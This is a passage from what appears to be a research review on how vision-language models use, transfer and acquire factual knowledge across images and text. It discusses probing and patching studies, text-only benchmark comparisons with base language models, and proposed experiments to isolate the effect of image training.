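For the last test, Venhoff and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal states. At each layer, a probe had to use the states at the words of the question to identify which of 50 kinds of object from ImageNet, a standard image collection, was in the picture. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well from the start. Because the test covered only kinds of object, it doesn't show how early each model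 can recognise a particular person or glacier.

#### Is late recognition the whole story?

Cohen and colleagues found similar timing when they asked a model to name the subject of a picture and, at a chosen layer, replaced the model's internal states for that picture with those from another. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the model always named the new subject when the swap came at any layer up to 14. The original subject became the more common answer only when the swap came at about layer 20 or later. In the two versions of LLaVA-MORE, this change came at about layers 17 and 24. Most of the information that decides the answer therefore moves from the picture to the words of the prompt in the middle of the network.

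A second experiment complicates the explanation. Cohen and colleagues froze the picture's states from an early layer until layer 20, so the language model could read the picture but not process it further. When they froze the states on entry, the SigLIP version of LLaVA-MORE could still name almost half of its entities. For those entities, the states contained the information needed for recognition before the language model processed them.

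Late recognition doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because identifying an entity early helped very little. In points, the drop was larger for entities identified early than for the rest, at 18.3 against 17.0 with the SigLIP encoder and 18.2 against 15.4 with CLIP. As a share of the score from names, the early group did slightly better, losing 44% against 50% with SigLIP and 41% against 44% with CLIP. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present in the picture's states but reach the words of the question too late to be useful.

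*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also traces the difference to how models process the picture. The researchers compared the internal components that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B use for five tasks, including counting, arithmetic and factual recall, when the same task is given in text and in pictures. On average, the text and picture versions shared only 18% of their components. But swapping the components that handle the question and produce the answer between the two versions did little harm, while swapping those that process the picture or the equivalent text did a lot.

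In that study, back-patching closed about a third of the gap between text and pictures on average, compared with the 13% that Venhoff and colleagues got on LLaVA. The two results don't conflict, because the larger figure comes from different models and covers all the tasks, not just factual ones. Both are consistent with later layers containing useful information that is unavailable to earlier layers.

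Teaching a model to name what it sees may not be enough for it to recall the related facts. Nikandrou and colleagues edited models to correct individual recognition errors, and many of the edits worked almost perfectly on the picture they targeted. But the models then scored between 7.6% and 28.1% on encyclopedic questions about the same pictures, and most answers were the same as before the edit. Most of the editing methods changed the second half of the language model, and Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that the entity may become available there too late for the model to recall facts about it. Another possible explanation is that the models didn't know the facts, since the smallest edited model answered only 32.4% of the encyclopedic questions correctly even when it had the name.

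### What happens when the model writes the name first

A model can get round the order of its layers by writing the entity's name, such as "Perito Moreno Glacier", before it answers. The name then becomes part of its input, and the name's tokens pass through every layer, starting with the first. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by prompting each model to describe the picture, identify the entity, summarise what it knew about it and then answer. The text baselines got a similar prompt without the description step.

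The results are in the last column of the table above. Pixtral-Large gained 15 points when answering from pictures, and its gap to the baseline shrank from 12 points to 1. GPT-4o and Gemini closed their gaps, and LLaVA-1.5-13B halved its gap. Since the prompt changed no weights, these models must already have held the facts, unless they worked out some of the answers from clues in the picture.

Smaller LLaVA models gained much less from step-by-step prompting. LLaVA-MORE improved by 5 points on pictures, but its baseline improved equally, so the gap stayed at 18 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, and its gap widened from 11 points to 17. Venhoff and colleagues say step-by-step prompting often made its responses less structured, which may have lowered its score. These models may have lost some facts, or they may just be poor at reasoning in steps, and this test can't show which.

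*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that reason before answering by default, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, on 1,257 questions about entities that appeared only in pictures. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the entity for a different one. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the questions they had missed this way, or roughly 65% of all the questions they had missed.

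PopVQA and Venhoff and colleagues' test filtered out recognition errors before measuring the gap, but recognition may still account for some of it. When Min and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B name the entities in 2,264 pictures eight times each, it named only 693 correctly every time. So a model may pass the filter by naming an entity correctly once, then fail to recognise it when asked the factual question.

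Some recognition errors happen because the model fails to retrieve knowledge it has. Min and colleagues took pictures that a model identified in some attempts but not in others, and inserted a sentence into a failed attempt just before its first wrong guess. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised the success rate by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. The details were strong hints, since the researchers kept only those from which another model could name the entity without seeing the picture, but the models had enough knowledge to use them.

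They then trained two small Qwen3.5 models with a reward for mentioning such details. Scores on factual questions about pictures rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points on average. The training contained no factual questions and none of the test entities, so the gain came from better use of knowledge the models already had.

### Category knowledge can reach pictures without training

Text knowledge does sometimes carry over to pictures without any teaching. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) joined a frozen Qwen3 language model to a frozen vision encoder, DINOv2, and trained only the projector between them. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, so all knowledge of words had to come from the language model.

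The training questions asked whether a picture contained a particular kind of thing, such as a koala or a crow. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every question about the 53 broader categories, such as animal, bird and vehicle, then asked the model about those categories in new pictures. With Qwen3-8B, the model scored 78.4 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. Smaller Qwen3 models also beat this baseline, while versions with random weights in place of the trained language model scored close to it.

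The language model had learned from text that a crow is a bird, and it applied this to pictures of crows although no training example had connected a picture with the word "bird". Since its weights never changed, this is a clear case of a model applying existing text knowledge to pictures.

However, the knowledge from text carried over to pictures only when the pictures in a category looked alike. Xu and colleagues repeated the training with scrambled labels, so that "crow" might go with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. The models still learned the specific labels, but Qwen3-8B's score on the broader categories fell to 50.0. When the labels were scrambled only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins, it scored 79.8, as good as with the true labels. Across the 53 categories, visual similarity also predicted how well a model did, but its score on the same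 categories in text did not.

This helps explain why a frozen model does so well here while the models in the other studies struggle. Birds look like other birds, so a projector that has learned crows and parrots will probably give all birds similar vectors, close to what the language model associates with the word "bird". Resemblance rarely reveals facts about particular entities. Argentina's glaciers look too much like Chile's for a model to tell the country from appearance, so it has to identify the specific glacier and then recall what it knows about it, which the LLaVA models often fail to do.

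## Does image training make a model better at questions asked in text alone?

The frozen Qwen3 model that recognised birds in pictures used category knowledge it had learned from text. Several studies report that image training can also help with text, with models beating their base language models on questions that include no picture. A higher score could mean that a model has learned new facts or that it uses old ones better, and some of the tests don't require stored facts.

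### Questions about categories

Qin and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies. They built their test from GQA, whose pictures each come with a list of objects and their attributes. A program turned each list into a written description so that a text-only model could answer the questions. They then replaced the object's name in each question with the names of broader categories from WordNet, a database of how word meanings relate. If the description mentions a dog, the questions ask about a dog, a canine, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. The description never says that a dog is a mammal, so the model has to know it.

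Each question came with four more about things absent from the scene, such as fruit. A model earned credit only if it got all five yes-or-no questions right, which would happen about 3% of the time with random guessing. The test, TaxonomiGQA, has 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes.

The study used three scores. If a model answers the dog, canine and mammal questions correctly but misses vertebrate and animal, its overall accuracy is 3 out of 5. Its conditional accuracy is 2 out of 4, because that score covers only the broader categories, and only for objects whose original question the model got right. Its hierarchical consistency is zero, because that score requires every answer in the chain to be right.

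Six of the seven vision-language models beat their base language models. LLaVA-1.5 did not beat its base, Vicuna. Qwen2.5-VL had the clearest lead, especially on the two stricter scores.

A control for leaked test data left out the scene descriptions. Without them, the vision-language models got 49% to 60% of the original questions right, compared with 89% to 99% with them. The models' training histories are also evidence against a leak. LLaVA-1.5 had trained on GQA and gained nothing, while the two models with the clearest gains, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, had not trained on it.

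Other doubts apply to particular pairs. Two of the six winners are versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, whose text weights Meta froze, so their lead probably comes from some other difference between the released models or from how the software ran them. Molmo was instruction-tuned and the Qwen2 model it was compared with was not, so its gain may come more from that tuning than from image training. Of the six winners, only Qwen2.5-VL is free of all these doubts, including the one about GQA.

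#### Did the models learn anything new about categories?

Qin and colleagues considered two hypotheses. Image training might have changed the models' knowledge of categories, or it might have left that knowledge unchanged and made the models better at applying it to a task.

To test the first, they asked the models directly whether one thing is a kind of another, such as whether a cat is a feline. This test, TAXOMPS, covers the same 276 pairs of categories, again with four false statements for each true one. Apart from one Llama pair, the vision-language models and their base models scored about the same. Because the two tests share this format, a general change in how readily the models answer "yes" can't easily explain the gains on TaxonomiGQA either.

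The researchers also compared how the models arrange concepts internally. Using the vectors that turn a model's final state into a prediction of the next word, they measured how similar every two concepts were, then correlated these similarities between each vision-language model and its base. The correlations ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. The two models in each pair also matched WordNet's arrangement about equally well. In the vectors for incoming words, no vision-language model placed categories closer to their members than its base did.

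These results favour the second hypothesis, but they don't rule out some new knowledge. Both models in most pairs did well on the direct questions, which leaves little room for an improvement to show. The vector comparisons cover only the word tables at the two ends of the network, whereas Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to feed-forward layers in between. The two lowest correlations, 0.95 and 0.96, belong to Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, the models that gained most. Still, the base models already answered correctly when asked whether a dog is a mammal, as one would expect if image training improved their use of a fact they already had.

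#### How the models represent the questions

The evidence for better use comes from inside the Qwen2.5 pair. For each question, Qin and colleagues measured how close the model's internal state for the object in the description was to its state for the right category, compared with the closest of the four wrong ones:

$$\Delta = \cos(h_{\text{dog}}, h_{\text{mammal}}) - \max_{j}\, \cos(h_{\text{dog}}, h_{\text{wrong}_j})$$

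Here each h is the internal state at that word. In most layers of both models, a larger Δ was associated with correct answers. This association was often stronger in the vision-language model, and it sometimes reversed in the base model.

They then looked at the last internal state before the answer, which summarises the whole question. In the vision-language model, a straight line separated questions naming a true category from those naming a false one with fewer errors. The correct answer to every question in this analysis was "no", so the separation can't simply reflect whether the model was about to say yes or no. These results are correlations, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, and don't show that the clearer separation causes the better answers.

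In a final analysis of why pictures might help, the researchers used photographs from a separate collection to measure how much members of a category look alike. Qwen2.5-VL did better on categories whose members look similar, with an estimated effect of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). The effect for the text-only model was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which is not significant. But the difference between the two effects is 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.25 if the estimates are treated as independent, so the study has not shown that visual similarity matters more for the vision-language model's performance. The researchers call this analysis preliminary.

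### Everyday knowledge

CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with no passage to consult, so a gain on it seems more likely to reflect new knowledge. All three LLaVA models tested by Ratzlaff and colleagues gained 5 to 10 points on it, although Yu and Ananiadou's Llama 3 version lost 2 points.

Ratzlaff and colleagues suggested that the models had gained visual knowledge from image training. To check, they took 20 questions for each of three LLaVA models that the model got right and its base model got wrong, and sorted all 60 by hand. A third were about where things usually happen, such as where cars travel at very high speeds. Others were about what people do with objects, what things look like, or familiar events. In total, 60% were about something a picture could show. The other 40% were more abstract, such as what leads someone to commit murder.

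With only sixty cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 72%. A bigger problem is that the researchers did not also sort the questions that LLaVA lost, or a random sample of the whole test, for comparison. If 60% of all CommonsenseQA questions concern visible things, then finding the same share among the gains is not evidence that pictures helped. The sorting rule was also generous, because it counted any knowledge that a picture could show, whether or not the training pictures had shown it.

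*Modal Aphasia* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which text-only models had worse visual commonsense than models also trained on images. The blank-image control in *More Than Seeing* gives less support to the idea that images help. The largest model's commonsense advantage with real images came entirely from SIQA, a test about social situations, where it scored 63.0 against 58.7 with blanks. On PIQA, which tests everyday physics and should benefit most from images, the model with real images scored 77.8 and the one with blanks 78.6. Those models were trained on images from early on, so the result doesn't settle what happened to LLaVA, whose instructions also added a great deal of new text.

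### Truthfulness

In an early, direct test of that new text, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023, *Sight Beyond Text*) put several language models through LLaVA's training and then tested them without pictures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The table gives their scores, in percent, on one multiple-choice version.

| Base language model | Before image training | All weights trained | LoRA |
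|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 34.1 | 35.8 | |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.0 | 35.8 | |
| LLaMA2 7B | 38.9 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA2-chat 7B | 44.6 | 41.0 | 44.6 |

With LoRA, LLaMA2 gained 7.1 points and overtook LLaMA2-chat, which Meta had tuned on more than a million human judgements. Models that already followed instructions either did not improve or got worse.

Vicuna is LLaMA with extra training on conversations. After image training, the two had the same score on one version of TruthfulQA and were within 0.2 points of each other on the other two. They still differed on MMLU, a test of exam knowledge, where LLaMA scored 27.7 and Vicuna 44.0. LLaMA's truthfulness had risen slightly while its MMLU score fell by 9 points. These truthfulness scores therefore seem to depend more on a model's habits of answering, which the LLaVA instructions replaced, than on how many facts it holds.

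Tu and colleagues then trained LLaMA2 and its chat version on the same 80,000 instructions with the pictures removed. These models scored nearly as well on truthfulness and ethics as those trained with pictures, which added 2.5 points on average. The researchers credited the quality of the instruction text, but argued that the text is good because it is based on real pictures. The blank-image runs in *More Than Seeing* later showed the same pattern at larger scale.

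### Finding things in a long text

Some of the clearest gains are on questions that need no stored knowledge because the answer is in the text. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio et al., 2026) tested models on long lists of statements such as "Mary lives in Paris" and asked where one of the people lived. A harder version added a second list saying who liked which food, then asked for the city of the person who likes oranges. Across three generations of Qwen models, the vision-language versions did better than the text-only versions as the lists grew. In one comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%.

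The study's explanation concerns binding, the way a model keeps track of which things go together. A model can bind by position, so if John is the third name, it answers with the third city. It can also bind by content, which the paper calls symbolic binding, by finding John and following the link to his city. The positional shortcut works well on short, regular lists but breaks down on lists longer than those the model was trained on.

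To isolate the effect of images, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch. It read descriptions such as "red circle and green triangle", then a list assigning an item to each shape, and had to name the item that went with a colour. The training lists had at most eight shapes. The text-only model was perfect at that length but averaged only 37.2% on longer lists. They then trained it on the same task with images of the shapes in place of the descriptions, and afterwards on a mixture of 80% text and 20% images. Without ever training on more than eight shapes, the model raised its average on longer text lists to 69.5%.

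An image takes up many more tokens than a short phrase, so the model might have improved only because it got used to longer inputs. To test this, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens between the text descriptions. This raised the text-only model to 57.5%, which accounts for a good part of the gain but not all of it, since the image-trained model reached 83.6% with the same treatment.

Buzeta and colleagues also tested whether each model bound by position or by content. They built pairs of inputs on which the two strategies give different answers, copied internal states from one run into the other, and checked which answer the model gave. The text-only model bound almost entirely by position in its last layer, and the image-trained one mostly by content. They think this is because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position isn't useful. The image-trained model kept this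 strategy when it returned to text.

The large models showed a similar but smaller shift. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding was 1.22 in Qwen2.5 and 1.28 in Qwen2.5-VL, and it rose from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's extra text training may also have contributed to its higher ratio.

Better binding could also explain part of the gain on TaxonomiGQA, where a model has to find the right object in a description and check its attributes. It probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Qwen2.5-VL's lead was especially clear on conditional accuracy. This metric counts only objects whose original question the model answered correctly, so the model had already found those objects in the text.

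### Problems about space

Pictures show where things are, so image training might help with spatial problems described in words. In *More Than Seeing*, the largest model averaged 44.3% on text-only spatial tests after training with real images and 39.9% after training with blank ones. The most consistent gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning moves. The two versions scored almost the same on closed-book questions, which suggests that the pictures improved spatial reasoning without adding facts.

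The size of the gain is uncertain, because each model had a single training run and some scores changed a lot between checkpoints. On Blocksworld, where the task is to find a sequence of moves that builds a tower, the model trained with blanks went from 5.9% to 21.0% between its last two checkpoints. The model trained with real images finished at 27.6%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for the source of such skills inside finished models. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for images, took the difference as a direction v, and removed that direction from every internal state h while the model answered text-only questions:

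$$h \leftarrow h - (h^\top v)\, v$$

In Chameleon-7B, a unified model from Meta, this lowered accuracy on a task about following directions by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6 points. Scores on MMLU-Pro hardly changed in most of the models tested, so the knowledge needed for exams doesn't seem to depend on this direction.

It is harder to say whether image training created the direction. Removing it from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, had almost no effect, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that image training had introduced it in Chameleon. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, not from LLaMA-7B, so there is no reason to expect a direction found in one to matter in the other. The Qwen comparison is fairer. In the text-only Qwen2.5, removing the direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL hurt spatial tasks 18.5 points more than the controls, so image training seems to have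 built on something the text model already had.

*A failure of Imagination* found no spatial benefit from image training. Its test gives a model Python code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, in shuffled order, and asks how many of each there are. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral counted well when shown the finished picture, but from the code they did no better than their base language models. Probes of their internal states also found no more visual structure than in the base models. Following a route described in words may rely on a less precise sense of space than working out angles from coordinates, which could explain the different results.

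The models could learn the skill, though. The researchers copied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave the copy only the code, and trained it to reproduce the original model's internal states when given the picture. They never mentioned counting during this training. In most tests, the copy counted shapes from code better than both the original and the text-only model, an improvement that ordinary image training had not produced. These tests included scenes with up to eight shapes, although the copy had trained on no more than four.

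### Reading text as pictures

These studies all used pictures of scenes or shapes, but two others used pictures of text. *See the Text* (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on instructions rendered as images, which raised its scores on five text-only benchmarks more than fine-tuning on plain text did. The extra gain is unlikely to come from new facts, since an image of a sentence contains no more facts than the sentence itself.

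*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compared training on page images of documents with training on text extracted from the same documents. Training on the images gave better results across several base models and benchmarks. Here the images contain more information than the text, because extraction drops figures and page layout and often garbles equations, so some of the gain could be new knowledge. Closed-book questions about facts that appear only in the figures would test this.

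## Do vision-language models know entities that their text-only base did not?

Showing that image training has added knowledge of a person, place or work requires finding a fact that the vision-language model can produce and its base language model cannot, even when the base model is given the entity's name. Some released models appear to meet this test, but each result has more than one explanation.

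### One model that beat its base

In the comparison of 14 models by Venhoff and colleagues, only one did better from pictures than its text baseline did from names when answering directly. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 53% of the questions right, and the text-only Qwen2.5-72B got 49%. If the two sets of 1,000 answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{1000} + \frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

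The 4-point lead is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, or p ≈ 0.07. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test such as McNemar's could be more decisive. If the models disagreed on only 200 questions, the net gain of 40 would be 2.8 standard errors, but the published totals don't show how often they disagreed. Even if pictures and names worked equally well for every model, the chance of at least one lead this large in 14 comparisons would be about 40%.

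The test also counted only entities that the vision-language model could name from the picture. This favours that model if image training taught it a lot about the things it can recognise, and the result doesn't cover entities it failed to name. For Pixtral-12B, this step removed about 24% of the examples. Venhoff and colleagues looked through 100 of them and found no bias towards any subject, but they didn't report a similar check for Qwen.

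With a prompt to reason step by step, Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept its 4-point lead, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL went from 2 points behind to 8 points ahead (43% to 35%). An 8-point lead is too large to be chance, but the prompts differed, since the vision-language models also had to describe the picture and could write a longer explanation. Under the same pair of prompts, Gemma 3 12B scored 46% from pictures and 41% from names with the same weights, so a lead of several points can appear without any difference in stored facts.

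Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL did well because its image training covered more than 4 trillion tokens, which taught it to use its base model's knowledge. That could explain why it matched its base but not why it beat it. If the lead is real, there are several other possible sources:

- Captions and documents in the image-training data may have stated facts that the base language model had not learned.
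- The image-training data may have been more recent. This probably matters little here, because the questions came from a collection of Wikipedia images published in 2021, before either model existed.
- The pictures may have contained clues to the answers.
- The model may have learned facts from the pictures themselves.

One missing score would help separate these explanations. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B also beat its base when both were given only the names, clues in the pictures could not explain that advantage.

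### Clues in the picture

Cohen and colleagues removed PopVQA questions that anyone could answer by looking at the picture, such as a person's eye colour, but less obvious clues remained. Qwen2-VL scored higher on paintings when it saw the picture instead of the title, which they attributed to these clues. No other model did better on paintings with the picture, and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 29.9% with the title to 12.8% with the picture.

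A title such as "Self-Portrait" could refer to hundreds of works, whereas the picture may reveal the painter's style. A model probably learns to recognise styles from images, but that isn't a stored fact about the particular painting. PopVQA also compares each model only with itself, so it can't show that image training added anything to the base model.

One way to check for clues is to replace the picture with a written description. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, testing 21 models on 30,000 new questions that combine pictures with facts from Wikipedia. The models averaged about 5% with the question alone, 11% with the description and 43% with the picture, so clues that a description can convey account for only a small part of the score on these questions. The same control on PopVQA's paintings would show how much of Qwen2-VL's gain came from guessing.

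### Asking by name

Text-only questions avoid the problem of clues. Two reports on InternVL, a family of open vision-language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, include closed-book scores for 14 pairs of models. *InternVL3* (2025) compares its models with Qwen2.5 chat models, and *InternVL3.5* (2025) compares its models with Qwen3. Each table cell gives the text-only model's score, then the vision-language model's, in percent.

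| Text-only model | Vision-language model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | InternVL3-1B | 24.2 → 21.5 | 8.2 → 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | InternVL3-2B | 39.8 → 41.2 | 15.2 → 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | InternVL3-8B | 55.8 → 51.5 | 17.9 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | InternVL3-14B | 65.1 → 67.4 | 19.7 → 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | InternVL3-38B | 65.8 → 70.1 | 19.7 → 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | InternVL3-78B | 74.0 → 74.7 | 23.8 → 39.0 |
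| Qwen3-0.6B | InternVL3.5-1B | 18.7 → 20.4 | 11.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | InternVL3.5-2B | 30.6 → 31.7 | 21.4 → 23.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | 39.9 → 40.2 | 29.3 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 52.0 → 49.7 | 36.5 → 32.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | InternVL3.5-14B | 60.9 → 55.3 | 42.2 → 36.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 58.4 → 57.6 | 42.5 → 36.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | InternVL3.5-38B | 63.4 → 59.9 | 45.8 → 40.1 |
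| Qwen3-235B-A22B | InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 73.7 → 74.8 | 54.8 → 50.4 |

InternVL3's gains on Natural Questions, up to 15.2 points, probably come from a change in how it phrases answers rather than from new facts. The text-only scores it started from are suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-72B got 74.0% on TriviaQA but only 23.8% on Natural Questions, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B got 52.0% and 36.5%. A model that knows far more trivia is unlikely to know so much less about what people search for on Google. More likely, Qwen2.5's chat models phrased their answers in a way that the scoring marked wrong. On TriviaQA, InternVL3's average change was only +0.3 points.

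InternVL3.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its Natural Questions scores fell at every size from 4 billion parameters upward, by as much as 5.8 points, and its TriviaQA scores fell by 1 point on average. Its average over 16 text benchmarks still rose at every size, mostly because of large gains on other benchmarks, such as MATH (competition problems), where the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60.8 to 93.3.

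The models in each pair differ in more than image training. Both started from the same pretrained model, but the text-only one had its own later training in chat and instructions. About a quarter of InternVL3's multimodal pretraining data was text only, and both InternVL reports attribute part of their language gains to extra text training. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of images, but it shows no consistent gain in factual knowledge.

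Neither report uses PopQA or SimpleQA, so a gain limited to obscure entities could go unnoticed. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* doesn't test for this either, because its knowledge tests are exams. On four of those exams, the largest Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering scored 0.1 to 4.0 points lower than its text-only counterpart.

### Matching an appearance to a name

Image training most directly teaches a model to link an entity's appearance to its name. A text-only model may have learned where the Portuguese Synagogue in Amsterdam sent its books in 1979, but it cannot identify the building in a photograph. The link between the building's appearance and its name is new knowledge, even if the model had already learned every other fact about the building from text.

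Much of the link exists before image training begins, because developers usually start with a vision encoder that has learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Boundaries of Vision Prior Knowledge in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how well an encoder knows each entity. An encoder such as CLIP comes with a text encoder, and the two produce similar vectors for a picture and a matching description. For each picture, the researchers ranked a list of candidate entities by how well their descriptions matched it, and then averaged the correct entity's position over its m pictures:

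$$\mathrm{Rank}_e = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{rank}\big(\phi(I_e^{(i)}, T_e)\big)$$

Here φ is the cosine similarity between the picture I and the description T of entity e. A rank of 1 means the encoder always puts the right entity first.

One study combined three encoders with three language models to train nine vision-language models. It kept only questions that a model answered correctly when told "This is" followed by the entity's name, and removed those the model could answer without any picture or name. Any remaining failures should therefore come from how the model processes the picture. With the CLIP encoder and Vicuna, accuracy was 87% lower for entities with ranks above 3,000 than for those with ranks below 500. The drop was 100% with Llama 3.1 and 21% with Qwen2.5. These differences with the same encoder suggest that the language model also matters, or that the groups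 of hard-to-recognise entities were small.

Training the language model on questions about these entities, with the encoder frozen, gave uneven results. For entities ranked above 3,000, two of the three CLIP-based models got about a third worse. Liang and colleagues then trained the encoder on pairs of pictures and names before training the whole model on factual questions. The synagogue's rank improved from 516 to 10, and the model could now answer from a picture that the synagogue's books went to Israel.

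Across the nine models, this scored 2.2 points higher on average than training on the factual questions with the encoder frozen, but only 0.9 points higher than training on them with the encoder unfrozen. The 0.9-point gap is small enough to be chance. The training and test questions covered the same entities but asked for different facts, so teaching a model what something looks like can help it use other facts it learned from text.

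Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sight*, found that the choice of pictures matters too. They trained LLaVA further on landmark pictures, which they selected by how well the encoder matched each picture to the landmark's name. LLaVA recognised 8.7% of the test landmarks before this training. After training on 50,000 well-matched pictures, it recognised 14.2%, compared with 13.6% for randomly chosen pictures and 11.1% for poorly matched ones. The poorly matched pictures may simply have been worse photographs.

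Ma and colleagues' newer test suggests that recognition is still a serious limit. Some of its questions ask for a fact about one of several people or things in a picture, and others ask which one fits a given fact. Giving models the names raised scores on these questions by about 39 points. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so once current models have the name, they can recall much of what they fail to answer from pictures.

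### Facts that text leaves out

Models may learn more from images about things that people rarely write down. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of grass, which is usually green, though writers may seldom say so because readers already know. Similarly, news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes. Researchers call this mismatch between text and reality reporting bias.

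*The World of an Octopus* (2021) tested how reporting bias affects language models' knowledge of colour. It collected people's judgements of the typical colours of 521 common objects and compared them with language models' predictions. The predictions were closer to the skewed colour mentions in text than to the human judgements, and models also trained on images did better. The 2022 study extended the test to shape, material, size and which objects appear together, partly using a collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on images again did better, although reporting bias still affected them, and larger models were no better than smaller ones.

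Image-trained models might owe their advantage to captions, if captions mention colours more faithfully than other text does. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) tested this by counting the colour words that came directly before the names of common objects in 2.33 billion English captions from LAION, a collection of web images. The captions had reporting bias too, and the study concluded that their wording could not explain the advantage. This evidence is indirect, because the count misses phrases such as "the grass is green". The models compared also differed in ways other than their exposure to images, so none of these studies isolates the effect of image training on a finished language model.

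It is also unclear whether the old results apply to current models. Base language models are now far larger and trained on far more text, so they may already know the usual colours of things. Many developers also train on long machine-written captions that state details people leave out, so a model can learn that grass is green from the caption as well as from the picture. Wu and colleagues found gains on some text-only questions after adding up to 75 billion tokens of images and related text to 250 billion tokens of plain text. They attributed the gains to spatial and relational structure learned from images, but without a run on blank pictures, they couldn't rule out the added text as the cause.

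Text also tends to omit some visual facts about entities, such as what someone wore at a certain event. A third of Ma and colleagues' questions test such facts by showing one picture of an entity and asking about something visible only in a different picture. Giving the entity's name added only about 1 point on these questions. Model size didn't help much either. Qwen3.5 scored 50.7% with 9 billion parameters and 53.2% with 122 billion, whereas it went from 34.7% to 57.8% on questions that pick out someone by appearance and then ask for a written fact. The name may have added little because the models had stored few visual details it could bring back, or because they had already recognised many of the entities. The scores of around 50% probably don't come entirely from recall, since the picture supplied will often show the same feature.

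### A test that could settle it

To find out whether training on images adds facts about entities, researchers would need to start several training runs from the same text-pretrained language model and ask each resulting model the same text-only questions that refer to the entities by name.

| Run | What a gain would show |
|---|---|
| Base language model, no further training | Baseline |
| Captions with blank pictures | Compared with the baseline, the text taught new facts or improved recall of old ones |
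| Captions with real pictures | Compared with the blank-picture run, the pictures helped |
| Real pictures, with the tested facts removed from the captions | Compared with blank pictures and the same edited captions, the pictures themselves taught the facts |

The runs would share the same captions and pictures, so newer data couldn't favour one of them. Asking the questions without pictures would remove visible clues. The questions should include obscure entities, and the base language model should fail them even with a helpful context, such as the Wikipedia passages that Calderon and colleagues used. Otherwise, a gain might only mean better recall of facts the base model already knew. If two models differed on 10% of the questions, detecting a net gain of 2 percentage points would take about 2,000 questions.

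*More Than Seeing* comes closest to this design, but its models saw images from early in training. The last condition in the table is the hardest to meet, because a fact about a real entity may appear somewhere in the base model's training text, even if nobody can find it. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the entities.

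## Can a fact shown only in pictures later be stated in words?

Researchers can invent a person, badge or country, show a fact about it in the training pictures but not in the accompanying text, and later ask for that fact in a text-only question. A correct answer must then come from the pictures or from a lucky guess.

A model can learn from such pictures by reading them or by generating them. When it reads a picture, training only makes the right words more probable, so a detail that doesn't help to predict those words is unlikely to be stored in the weights. When a unified model learns to generate a picture, training penalises wrong details in the picture itself, such as the wrong number on a shirt, so the model has to store the right number in some form to draw it.

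### Learning by reading pictures

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people. Each had a name, a three-digit favourite number and a set of visible features, such as hair colour, clothing, expression and background. An image generator made 100 training pictures and one test picture of each person. A language model wrote the same number of descriptions, in the tone of someone describing a friend.

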